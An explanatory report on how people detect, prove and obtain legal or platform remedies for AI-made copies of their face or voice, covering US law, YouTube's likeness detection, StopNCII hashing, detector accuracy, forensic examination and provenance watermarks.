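# How people detect, prove and obtain remedies for AI copies of their face or voice

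## What a person must show, and to whom

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has made or altered so that it shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. The word probably comes from a Reddit user who took that name in 2017 and applied it to pornography with real people's faces swapped in (Rothman, 2026, *Reframing Deepfakes*). People now also use it for cloned voices, invented endorsements and fake speeches by politicians. Lawmakers often prefer "digital replica", meaning a realistic computer-made copy of a person's voice or appearance, though the definition varies from law to law. A voice clone is a model or recording that speaks new words in a particular person's voice.

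Victims in the United States have many laws to draw on. Rothman cites a count of 122 new deepfake laws between January 2023 and May 2025, and these add to claims that courts have heard for over a century. Matching a case to a law is difficult because each one requires proof of different facts, to a different degree of certainty.

### The facts

Most remedies rest on some selection from these:

- The item is synthetic. A person who sues for defamation has to show that what people saw was false. Someone who sues over an unauthorised advertisement may not need to, because the right of publicity (explained below) covers a genuine photograph as readily as an AI-made one.
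- It depicts them. This is usually easy with a face and harder with a voice, since plenty of people sound alike.
- They did not consent. The evidence is mostly the person's own word, plus any contract. Permission can also be partial. Rothman uses the term "deceptively-authorized" for deepfakes where someone agreed to one use of their voice or image and a company stretched that into another. She points out that the terms of service of X and Instagram include a licence to modify whatever users upload.
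- Who made or spread it. Posters hide behind throwaway accounts, and the person who made an image may not be the person who passed it round.
- A law forbids it, or harm followed. The details matter a lot here. Pennsylvania's criminal statute on forged likenesses covers fakes that are likely to deceive a reasonable person. A California civil statute on sexual deepfakes covers realistic images even if nobody takes them for real. A label reading "AI-generated" might therefore help a defendant in Pennsylvania and do nothing for one in California.

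### Burdens and standards of proof

"Burden of proof" covers two duties, according to the New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence to give a jury a rational basis for deciding in one's favour. A party who fails to do this loses before the jury weighs the evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the jury. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI 200 Obligation to Prove More Likely True Than Not True*, a model jury instruction, jurors who cannot decide whether something is more likely true than not must conclude that the party with this burden did not prove it. Jurors may well be undecided when two experts disagree about whether a recording is synthetic.

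How convincing the evidence has to be depends on the question and the court. The lowest relevant standard is "evidence sufficient to support a finding". A judge applying it decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that a fact is true. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, has proposed rewording the standard to ask what a jury "could reasonably find". Berman (2026) explains in *My Old Friend, "Conditional Relevance," May Not Be Dead* that the test would stay the same under the new wording.

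The usual standard in a civil case is preponderance of the evidence. The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western states, defines this as "more probably true than not true". A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Ninth Circuit's *6.5 Reasonable Doubt* defines this as proof that leaves jurors "firmly convinced" of guilt, though it need not rule out every possible doubt.

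Suppose a man sues his former business partner over a fake recording in which the man seems to insult a client. His only evidence of who made it is an email from the partner's address boasting about the recording. Without the email, his case might never reach a jury. Before the jurors can see it, the judge must decide whether a reasonable jury could find that the partner wrote it. The judge lets them see it because it came from the partner's address and uses a nickname for the client that few people knew. The partner then testifies that an assistant also had the password. The man wins if the jurors still think the partner probably made the recording, even if they have some doubt, but he loses if they find the evidence evenly balanced. In a criminal trial on the same evidence, jurors who thought the partner probably did it should acquit, because it would still be reasonable to think the assistant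 did it.

### Where a victim can turn

The quickest place to go is usually the platform that carries the copy, which can delete the material and suspend the account but won't pay the victim. Platforms ask for little proof. The victim files a complaint, and staff or software check it against the company's rules. Platforms can accept so little proof partly because Section 230, a federal law discussed below, protects services from suits over removing objectionable material in good faith. A platform therefore risks little by believing a complainant, though it often risks just as little by ignoring one. The main exception is intimate images, for which the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to have a removal procedure.

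A regulator, such as a state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission, can take action against the company behind a tool or platform. In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. Attorneys general from 31 states, three territories and the District of Columbia followed with a joint letter, according to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?*. A person who complains to a regulator does not formally have to prove anything, since the agency gathers its own evidence and carries the burden of proof if it goes to court. But the complainant has no control over the process. The agency chooses its cases, and a win may change a product without compensating any individual.

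The police can find out who made an image by searching phones and obtaining account records, which victims mostly can't do. A credible report is enough to start an investigation, but an arrest requires probable cause and a conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Parents*, a story for the North Carolina station WRAL, Littlehales (2026) reported on a teenager who faces multiple sexual exploitation charges over AI-altered images of girls. Criminal cases are meant to punish, although a court may also order restitution after a conviction.

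Compensation comes mainly through the civil courts. A civil judge can also order the defendant to stop, and the plaintiff usually has to prove the case only by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. But the plaintiff has to run and fund the case, find someone to sue and prove every element of a recognised claim. Baldocchi notes that courts have usually limited such claims to the individual offender, who may well have no money.

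### Publicity, privacy and defamation claims

The right of publicity is the right to control the use of one's name, face or voice. It exists mostly under state law and dates from the early 1900s. Rothman finds some version of it in almost every state and finds that no state has rejected it for living people. The Congressional Research Service counts statutes in 25 states. In California's judge-made version, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant used her identity, that the defendant gained some advantage by it (commercial or not), that she did not consent, and that injury resulted. She doesn't have to be famous. Some states' laws are narrower. New York's statute covers only uses for advertising or trade, so it might not cover a cruel clip that someone shares for free. Damages are another weak point, because an unknown person's face has no obvious market price. California's statute offers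 a fixed sum as an alternative to actual damages, but that sum is only $750, according to the Right of Publicity Roadmap, Rothman's survey of state laws.

Privacy law overlaps with the right of publicity, which some states treat as the same claim, and also includes the claim of false light. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1802. False Light* (2025) requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant publicly disclosed material that put her in a false light, in a way that a reasonable person in her position would find highly offensive. One version of the instruction also requires "clear and convincing evidence", a standard between preponderance and reasonable doubt, that the defendant knew of the false impression or recklessly disregarded the truth. A related claim, public disclosure of private facts, is hard to apply to deepfakes. It concerns private information, according to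 the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1801. Public Disclosure of Private Facts* (2025), and a fake nude arguably discloses none, so a plaintiff who proves that the image is synthetic may undermine her own case.

A defamation plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about her to someone else, that it damaged her reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. To prove fault, a private person usually needs to show only carelessness about the truth, while a public figure must show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A video can count as a statement of fact, since realistic footage of an official taking a bribe amounts to an assertion that she took one. The claim is much weaker if the clip is plainly labeled as fake, because viewers are then not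 deceived. Rothman argues that the humiliation and loss of control can remain even so, which is a reason for laws that do not depend on deception.

### Section 230

Whichever claim a victim chooses, Section 230 of the Communications Act largely determines whom she can sue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), the law bars a claim if the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the content, and someone else supplied that content. A defamation suit against a social network over a user's clip therefore normally fails, but the law does not protect the person who made and posted the clip.

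A service loses Section 230 protection if it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service observes in a separate note that immunity does not extend to content a service helped create. Image generators may therefore fall outside the protection, since they do much more than store a user's file. The law also has exceptions, including federal criminal prosecutions and laws "pertaining to intellectual property". Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the right of publicity falls under the intellectual property exception. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a newscaster's suit over a dating advertisement that used her photograph, the Third Circuit held that it does.

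### Three situations

The hardest fact to prove varies a great deal with the case. A voice actor who finds a clone of her voice on sale in text-to-speech software knows whom to sue, because the seller is a company with customers and an address. The dispute is over consent. According to Rothman, two actors who sued the company Lovo had recorded their voices for pay and had understood that the use was for "research purposes only". An actor in that position has to show that the clone is of her voice and that the sale went beyond what she agreed to. If the company holds the rights in the original recordings, copyright law can override a state publicity claim. Her loss is fairly easy to describe, since it is the fee for work that the clone now does.

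If a video advertisement for a fraudulent investment scheme uses the face of a private person, such as a retired nurse, nobody will seriously argue that she consented. But the scammers are anonymous and quite possibly abroad, so she turns to the platform that ran the advertisement, and Section 230 may block her claim against it. California's publicity statute, *Civil Code section 3344*, also exempts the owners and employees of an advertising medium unless they are shown to have known that the use was unauthorised. The statute's list of media runs from newspapers to billboards and does not mention websites, but it is not exhaustive. A dated written complaint to the platform would be useful evidence of knowledge, though only for advertisements that ran after it. If she has lost no money herself, it is unclear what a court would award her beyond a token sum.

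The last situation is a fake nude of a student. In June 2026, families sued a Pennsylvania private school and several unnamed AI companies, Law360 reported in *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. The suit now has 13 students and 18 parents as plaintiffs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026), which describes the amended complaint of November 23. The families allege that two male students used AI image generators to make about 350 explicit images of at least 59 girls, from sources including yearbooks and Instagram, and that both boys pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 59 felony counts. The court has made no findings on these allegations.

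If the pleas are as the families describe, it is largely settled who made the images, and a girl doesn't need to prove that to get a platform to delete one. The families still have to prove that others share the blame. They say that the school received an anonymous tip in November 2023 and neither reported it nor investigated it properly. They have so far been unable to name the makers of the software, whom the complaint lists as "John Doe AI Companies 1-10".

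## Finding the copies: YouTube's likeness detection and StopNCII

Many people learn of an AI copy of their face or voice by chance, or from someone who has come across it. Paul Lehrman, one of the two actors who sued Lovo, heard his voice on a podcast. According to *YouTube AI Policy 2026*, a blog post by AIR Media-Tech, which sells services to creators, video creators often learn of a fake when a viewer sends them a link, sometimes weeks after the upload.

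Sexual deepfakes are especially likely to stay hidden. The Revenge Porn Helpline, a British service for adults, received only 63 reports of people sharing synthetic sexual images in 2025, up from 58 the year before. Mortimer, in *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, thinks the true number is much higher. People often make these images to impress one another, so the person shown may never learn that the images exist.

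Someone who suspects that copies exist can upload a photograph to a face-search engine such as PimEyes, which returns pictures of similar faces from public websites. This can find a fake that an ordinary search would miss because the caption doesn't mention the person's name. But the engine also returns lookalikes, and it can't search private chats. The user has to go through the results herself, including any on pornography sites. The technique also works on other people's faces, so a stalker can use it too.

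Matching services do some of this work by checking uploads automatically. YouTube's service compares faces, while StopNCII, which covers only intimate images, compares pictures.

### How YouTube's likeness detection works

YouTube opened its likeness detection tool in stages. Members of its Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue with creators, got it from October 2025. A pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists followed in March 2026, then entertainers and their agents in April, according to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026). Since May 2026 YouTube has been extending it to all creators aged 18 or over, which Android Authority reported means virtually any eligible user. Users must own or manage a channel, and YouTube still calls the tool experimental and doesn't offer it in some countries. The age limit excludes schoolchildren, probably including most of the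 girls in a case like the Pennsylvania one.

To enrol, a person submits a government-issued ID and a short selfie video. YouTube checks these to stop people from enrolling a face that isn't theirs, which can take up to five days. It then uses the selfie video and images from the person's own uploads to compute a "likeness template", a mathematical description of the face. Software compares each new upload with the enrolled templates once, much like Content ID, YouTube's older system for finding copyrighted music and footage. It doesn't scan older videos, so it won't find a fake posted before the person enrolled.

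Possible matches appear in a review queue, which the person can filter by views or channel size. For each video, the person can request removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright request if the video reuses their own footage, or archive the match and leave the video up. Some matches will be genuine footage, such as a clip that another channel has reposted, so the person has to judge which videos are fake, perhaps with the help of detection software.

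YouTube warns that the tool also misses fakes, but its help page gives no rate for either kind of error. The company has called the number of removal requests "very small", according to Sato in *Youtube likeness detection ai deepfake expansion all adults*. That might mean harmful fakes are rare on YouTube, or that the scan misses many of them, since nobody files a request about a video they never see.

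Coverage of voices is still patchy. As of April 2026 the tool matched faces only. In September, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) reported that YouTube was adding voice as an extra layer to make matches more accurate, but *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout) described voice as coming later. On 4 December YouTube began rolling out a separate tool that detects AI imitations of a participating artist's singing voice (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). A teacher whose cloned voice narrates a video over stock footage probably can't count on either tool, but she can still file a privacy complaint by hand if someone tells her about the video.

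### What YouTube will remove

YouTube doesn't promise to remove everything people report. Under its privacy guidelines, reviewers consider whether the content is synthetic and realistic, whether it uniquely identifies the person, and whether the uploader disclosed that it is synthetic. They also consider whether it is parody or satire or has other public-interest value, and whether it shows a public figure doing something sensitive, such as committing a crime.

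If a company uses a real clip of someone in an advertisement without asking, YouTube's privacy rules won't help, because the footage is genuine. The right of publicity might help. The person can make a copyright claim only if they own the footage.

People also have to file their own complaints, with limited exceptions for representatives such as lawyers and guardians. According to PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over*, YouTube rejects complaints filed for coworkers or employees, but it lets managers and editors of an enrolled person's channel file for that person.

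A likeness claim can block a video completely. The uploader can accept the block or dispute it. In August 2026 YouTube announced four grounds for a dispute, which Rijo sets out in a second article, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026):

- The person gave explicit consent. YouTube expects documented permission, so an uploader with a signed release is in a good position.
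- The video is parody or satire, or serves the public interest. This calls for an editorial judgement.
- AI did not make or alter the content.
- The person doesn't appear in the video. This is the natural answer when the software has confused two people who look alike.

An "AI-generated" label isn't on the list, and Google says that labelling a video doesn't give the uploader permission to use someone's likeness. A claim doesn't count as a strike against the uploader's channel.

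For the person in the video, this procedure is much easier than a lawsuit. They prove their identity once, and after a block it is up to the uploader to object. How fair the procedure is to uploaders is harder to tell, because the August announcement gave no deadline for reviewing disputes and no figures on how many succeed, and it didn't specify whether a human reviews all of them.

In the same announcement, YouTube said that the video's details page will now show who filed the claim and whose likeness the software detected. YouTube had previously promised on its complaint form not to give the uploader the complainant's name without consent. Someone who fears the uploader, who may be an abusive former partner, might reasonably hesitate to file a claim.

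### Giving up a face scan to get protection

The demand for government ID annoyed creators, according to TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its industry-first likeness detection tool*. YouTube keeps the selfie video, the person's full legal name and the template for up to three years after their last sign-in, and deletes them if the person turns the tool off. It asks separately for permission to use face and voice templates to improve its detection models, and says it doesn't train Google's generative AI on the enrolment data without consent. These terms are fairly good, and the main worry is a data leak, because people can't change their face as they would a leaked password.

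A second objection concerns people who never enrolled. To find enrolled faces, the software has to scan everyone else's faces in new videos too, including children's. YouTube says it discards the data from these other faces immediately and can't use it to identify anyone. It doesn't ask these people for consent, relying instead on "legitimate interests", a ground in European data protection law that allows some processing without consent.

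Enrolling gives YouTube little new data about full-time YouTubers, because hours of their face footage are already on its servers. A private person who has never posted a video gives up considerably more, for a search that covers only one website. In July, Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* that TikTok was testing a similar tool. If other platforms follow, people may have to hand over the same data to each of them.

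### StopNCII

StopNCII.org avoids most of this problem because it never collects a face or an ID. "NCII" stands for non-consensual intimate images. The British charity SWGfL, which also runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, developed the service with Meta. Users must have been at least 18 when the image was made, must appear in it, and must still have the file. The image must be nude, semi-nude or sexual. Minors can use Take It Down, a similar service that is separate from the US Act of the same name.

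The process, according to the service's own *FAQ* and *How StopNCII.org Works*, goes like this:

1. The user selects pictures or videos on her own phone or computer.
2. Software on the device computes a hash of each one, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. The hash leaves the device, but the picture doesn't.
3. She receives a case number and a PIN. StopNCII can't recover them if she loses them, because it doesn't ask for her name.
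4. StopNCII sends the hashes to its member platforms, and to new members as they join. The platforms compare the hashes with what people upload.
5. If an upload matches, the platform checks it against its own rules and removes it if it breaks them. The user can follow the case online or withdraw it.

According to its FAQ, StopNCII accepts an AI-generated image if it shows the user and she has a copy. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses*, however, reported that the service doesn't work for AI-generated images.

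### Exact and perceptual hashes

StopNCII uses MD5 to produce an exact hash of each video. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single byte gives a completely different one. Accidental false matches are therefore extremely unlikely, but trimming one second off a video or saving it in a different format prevents a match. Many websites compress uploaded videos, so a copy downloaded from one site and posted on another may already have a new hash.

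For photographs StopNCII uses perceptual hashes, which summarise what the picture looks like. A toy version shows the idea. Divide a photograph into eight vertical strips and measure the brightness of each, from 0 for black to 255 for white:

200, 190, 180, 60, 50, 40, 170, 180

The average is about 134. Each strip above the average gets a 1 and each strip below it gets a 0, so the hash is 11100011. If a filter makes every strip 10 points brighter, the average also rises by 10, so the perceptual hash stays the same, while an exact hash of the file would change completely.

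Now suppose they crop out the two left strips and stretch the rest to the original width. The eight new strips have brightnesses of roughly 180, 100, 57, 50, 40, 127, 173 and 180. The average is about 113, so the hash is 10000111, which differs from the original hash in three of the eight places. Two unrelated pictures would typically differ in about four, so by this measure the cropped copy is almost as different from the original as an unrelated picture would be.

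A platform could catch the cropped picture by accepting up to three differences as a match. But 93 of the 256 possible eight-digit hashes are within three differences of the original, so it would also flag more than a third of unrelated pictures. Real perceptual hashes are much longer and use better calculations. PDQ, one of the two methods that StopNCII uses, has 256 binary digits, which makes it much easier to tell an edited copy from an unrelated picture. Even so, accepting more differences to catch more copies still risks flagging more unrelated pictures. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, advises services in its *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) to have staff check a larger share of matches if they tune perceptual matching to catch more copies. The guidance gives no measured error rates.

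Platform staff need to check images that match a hash because StopNCII never sees the original. A politician could submit the hash of an embarrassing news photograph, and the service could not tell that it wasn't an intimate image. The drawback for victims is that a stranger at the platform may look at their picture.

Neither kind of hash helps much against a new image of the same person. If someone puts the same holiday photograph through a nudification tool again and gets a different pose, the light and dark areas move and the old hash no longer matches. Face matching could in principle catch the new image. With hashing, the victim would have to get hold of each new image and hash it separately, and in the Pennsylvania school case the families allege about 350 images.

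### Copies that StopNCII can't reach

The requirement to have the file is a bigger obstacle for victims of deepfakes than for people whose real pictures leak. A woman who once sent a nude photograph to a boyfriend may still have it, and she can hash it before he posts it anywhere. A deepfake victim usually had no part in making the image, so she first has to find it and save a copy. StopNCII accepts a screenshot.

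Websites that haven't joined are out of reach, and so are most private messages, because most messaging services use encryption that prevents this sort of matching. Mortimer's figures on where the helpline's clients had their images shared suggest that these gaps matter. General pornography sites were the most common place, at 26.8%, and private channels such as email and direct messages made up 19.6%. These figures cover all kinds of intimate images, and deepfakes may spread differently.

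By November 2025, StopNCII was protecting 2 million images, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, and had supported over 785,000 cases, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). These figures count what people submitted, not how many uploads the platforms stopped. The helpline's removal rate of over 94% in 2025 comes from its staff reporting images to websites, and it excludes images that nobody found.

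### Who does the searching

YouTube's software searches for copies of an enrolled person's likeness, and that person reviews the results. People who haven't enrolled have to search and review the results themselves. With StopNCII, the victim has to find the first copy of each image, and the member platforms then look for further copies. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, survivors complained that traumatised women still have to search for images of themselves.

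In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove known identical copies of an intimate image once the victim has reported it. Britain has gone further in making platforms search for copies. Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom's codes of practice have recommended that certain services use hash matching, with a database at least as good as StopNCII's (Ofcom, *Statement*, 2026). A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 1st June 2026* (2026) describes this as a clear legal expectation that services will use perceptual hashing or an equivalent, so a filter or light edit shouldn't be enough to get a known picture back online.

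Ofcom has contacted 25 services it considers high-risk and has opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites it hasn't named, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services are now adopting StopNCII's system. Others have blocked visitors from the UK, which doesn't remove the images for viewers elsewhere.

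## Showing that a recording is synthetic

A person who finds a copy of herself may have to convince other people that AI made it. A platform's reviewer may take her word, but a defendant in a lawsuit can insist that the recording is genuine, and an employer may believe it is real. She can run the file through detection software, hire a specialist to examine it, or look for a record or hidden mark that the AI tool left behind. She can also use ordinary evidence, such as proof that she was somewhere else at the time.

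### What people can tell by eye and ear

American courts mostly rely on judges and jurors to decide whether a recording is genuine. Three Florida State scholars argue that this assumes people can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

People are not good at telling synthetic faces from real ones. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, asked 315 people to judge 128 faces each, drawn from a pool that was half real and half synthetic. They were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another group, who got some training and feedback after each answer, reached 59%. The synthetic faces did not depict real people, so the study doesn't show how well someone would spot a fake of a colleague.

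People also struggle to detect cloned voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners judged a clone and the original to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised clones as AI-made only about 60% of the time.

The generators in these studies are now old, and newer ones are more convincing. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Dartmouth who worked on both studies, told WBUR (2025) that people could no longer reliably tell real still images or voices from fake ones, and that video was close behind. A victim therefore can't count on jurors to recognize a fake for themselves, and an opponent's claim that the recording is obviously of the victim isn't good evidence that it's real.

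### How automatic detectors work

Developers build a detector by training a neural network to tell recordings they know to be genuine from others they know to be fake. Given a new file, the network returns a score, and the program reports a fake if the score is above a cut-off the developers have chosen. A lower cut-off catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

The network can learn any difference between the genuine and fake recordings it is trained on. The difference might be a trace of the generator, such as a faint repeating pattern in the pixels or an unnaturally clean silence between words, or it might come from how the recordings were collected. If most of the fakes came from a website that compresses video heavily, the network may learn to recognise heavy compression, and then flag a genuine clip from the same website. A new generator may leave none of the traces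 that the network learned to detect.

This is why a high score on an academic test can mean little. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tried to measure how well detectors do on fakes that people actually come across. It used 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, collected from social media and from users of a deepfake detection platform. The material came from 88 websites and covered 52 languages.

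The team compared detectors by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A 50% fall from a score close to 1 would leave a detector doing about as well as guessing.

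Commercial detectors and models trained further on the new material did better, but neither matched the accuracy of forensic analysts. The gain from further training suggests that detectors go out of date and need regular training on recent fakes. Actual accuracy may be somewhat lower than these figures, because a fake good enough to fool whoever labelled the collection would count as genuine.

Other tests have found much the same gap. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which presents a new detector and so has some interest in the failings of the old ones, reviews several of them:

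- On Chameleon, a set of AI images from online communities that fool human viewers, leading detectors did little better than chance.
- In a benchmark from the company Sumsub, simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors.
- Audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes, and blind tests of public detection websites, also found that they did worse on real material.

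The same review notes that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. The Sumsub result is probably the most worrying for victims, because a clip that people have downloaded and reposted a few times has already lost quality, even if nobody was trying to fool a detector.

Combining detectors hasn't solved the problem so far. Maura Grossman co-directs a Canadian team that is building a free tool for courts, in which several algorithms vote on whether AI made an item. *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (Loriggio, 2026) reports that she has tried it twice in real situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be helpful. A split vote is still less misleading than a confident wrong answer. Two attempts are very few, and the two-year project is only about halfway through.

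### What a positive result is worth

Even a detector with known error rates can mislead, because the chance that a flagged clip is fake depends on how common fakes are among the clips people test. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips, and people run 1,000 disputed clips through it. If 500 of the clips are fake, the detector flags 450 fakes and 50 genuine clips, so 90% of the flagged clips are fake. If only 50 are fake, it flags 45 fakes and 95 genuine clips, so about 32% of the flagged clips are fake.

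| | If 50 clips are fake | If 500 clips are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 45 | 450 |
| Genuine clips flagged | 95 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 90% |
| Fakes missed | 5 | 50 |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. But when only 50 clips are fake, it wrongly flags 95 of the 950 genuine clips and correctly flags 45 of the fakes, so most of the flagged clips are genuine. A juror who knew only that the detector had flagged a clip should think it probably genuine in the first case and probably fake in the second. The flag alone would meet the civil standard of "more likely than not" only in the second case.

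When a vendor reports that a clip is "90% likely to be AI-generated", the figure may be just the network's score or the share of fakes that the detector catches in the vendor's tests, neither of which is the probability that this clip is fake.

Nobody knows what share of disputed recordings are fake, and it must vary a lot by type of case. Police body camera footage, which the police store from the start, is rarely fake. If a student says that she never posed for a nude photograph, and a classmate had a nudification tool on his phone, the image is almost certainly fake. Farid estimates that half of widely viewed internet content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, but that is a poor guide to the share among recordings disputed in court.

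Courts can reason this way without arithmetic. In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario judge accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated body-camera footage. According to Lee's *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026), judges should decide such claims on the rest of the evidence under Canadian guidance.

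Detectors can also make more errors for some groups of people than for others. *Deepfakes in Court* (2024) describes detection technologies as both unreliable and biased. If a detector wrongly flags genuine videos of one ethnic group more often than others, for example, a flag on a video of someone from that group is weaker evidence that the video is synthetic, and the detector's overall error rate would not show this.

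The missed fakes in the table also matter to victims, because one fake in ten gets a clean result that its maker can then cite as proof that the recording is real.

### Examination by a specialist

A forensic examiner looks at one file in detail and can explain to a court what she found. Her methods include frame-by-frame analysis, blink analysis, and checks on brightness and pixel errors, according to NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025), a guide from an American association of court leaders. She then gives an opinion on whether someone altered the item. These are some of the things she may check:

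- **Metadata.** A file usually carries data about the device, the time and the software that saved it. A video supposedly from a phone may lack the fields that this model of phone writes, or may name an editing program. Metadata is easy to edit, so clean metadata proves little.
- **Compression.** Saving a photograph in a common format such as JPEG discards fine detail in small blocks. If someone pastes a new face into a photograph and saves it again, the face and the background may have been through different rounds of this, and the pixel errors can differ between them.
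- **Lighting.** Brightness should change across a face in a way that fits the light sources in the scene, and the shadows should agree.
- **Lips and sound.** A speaker has to close her lips to say "m", "b" or "p". If the mouth stays open on those sounds, someone may have replaced the soundtrack or generated the mouth.
- **Background sound.** Echo and hum should stay consistent through a recording made in one room. Joins and missing room noise suggest editing.

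The lighting and lip checks depend on generators making mistakes, and generators keep getting better. Early face swaps blinked too rarely, partly because developers had trained the generators on photographs of people with their eyes open. Developers fixed this after researchers pointed it out, so normal blinking is now almost no evidence that a video is real.

Other checks depend on having the original file. Social networks usually strip metadata and compress uploads, which destroys most of the compression evidence, and a screenshot preserves even less. A victim should therefore save the original file if she can get it, along with the web address, account name and date, and avoid forwarding it through a messaging app, which may compress it again. Sending a sexual image of a minor to anyone, even an expert, could count as distributing child sexual abuse material, so it is safer to go to the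 police and let them handle the file.

Experts did better than software on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, but the material in that test is from 2024. Grossman and Grimm wrote in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (2025) that telling authentic from fake content had become nearly impossible even for computer scientists. Farid has said that deepfakes now evade tools he built to catch them, according to Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). Examiners will sometimes have to report that they can't tell whether a recording is synthetic.

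### Provenance records and watermarks

When photographs were new in court, judges often asked for the negative or examined timestamps closely, Farid said in Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025). A provenance record is a digital equivalent. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies*. C2PA calls its records Content Credentials.

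When a camera that supports the standard takes a picture, it writes a short record that contains a hash of the picture and can include the time and the camera model. It then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and compute the hash again. If someone has changed the picture since, the hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, and an AI generator can sign a statement that it made the image.

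A valid provenance record shows which device or program signed the file. It doesn't show that the scene was real, since someone could point the camera at a screen playing a deepfake. The record is also easily lost, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and many websites remove such data from uploads.

Watermarks are harder to remove because they are in the content itself. Google's SynthID adds a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels of an image or the waveform of a sound clip. People don't notice the pattern, but a detection program can find it. The pattern is meant to survive ordinary cropping and compression, though heavy editing can weaken or erase it.

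A missing watermark or record proves almost nothing. Most genuine photographs have neither. Many AI tools don't add them, especially open-source models that people run on their own computers, and someone who wants to deceive will choose one of those or strip the mark. A checking program may also recognise only its own company's marks. If 500 of 1,000 clips are fake, and the checker finds a mark on 30% of the fakes and on none of the genuine clips, it finds 150 fakes. Of the 850 clips without a mark, 350 are still fake, so the absence of a mark lowers the chance that a clip is fake only from 50% to 41%.

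Finding a watermark is much more informative than not finding one. It shows that an AI tool processed the file, but the tool may only have sharpened a genuine photograph. Someone who wants to discredit a real and damaging picture could even run it through an AI editor to add the mark.

Farid suggested in Government Technology that AI companies could also store a hash of every image they generate, along with when they made it and for whom. A court could then ask OpenAI or Midjourney whether a disputed image is one of theirs. The companies would need perceptual hashes, which can still match an image after a website compresses it. Again, models that run on a private computer would leave no record.

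### The October 2026 panel

Experts who advise the federal courts don't seem to agree on how much to expect from detection. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a panel on deepfakes that opened the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and that she doesn't believe a scientific method of detecting them will exist. She added that there is no universal way to check content because each company has its own watermarking system, and that these systems will get better but never be fully reliable. Devin Norder, who works on product management at Meta, said that people can't tell the output of recent models from authentic material.

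Some mathematics supports a version of Anderson's view. The difference between generated and genuine images, d, can be measured on a scale from 0, where the two kinds are statistically identical, to 1, where they never overlap. If half of the images are fake, the best possible detector is right (1 + d)/2 of the time. That is 90% when d is 0.8, 60% when d is 0.2, and 50%, the same as guessing, when d is 0. Compressing every image in the same way can shrink d but never increase it.

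But nobody has shown that d will get close to zero for every kind of recording. A ten-minute video contains far more evidence than a single photograph, so tiny differences can add up over its length. Developers could also make generators leave a difference on purpose, as a watermark does. Anderson, whose work at OpenAI covers provenance, was making a prediction about images. She is well placed to know how good the generators are, but she was also speaking for a company that makes them and offers labelling as its answer to the problem.

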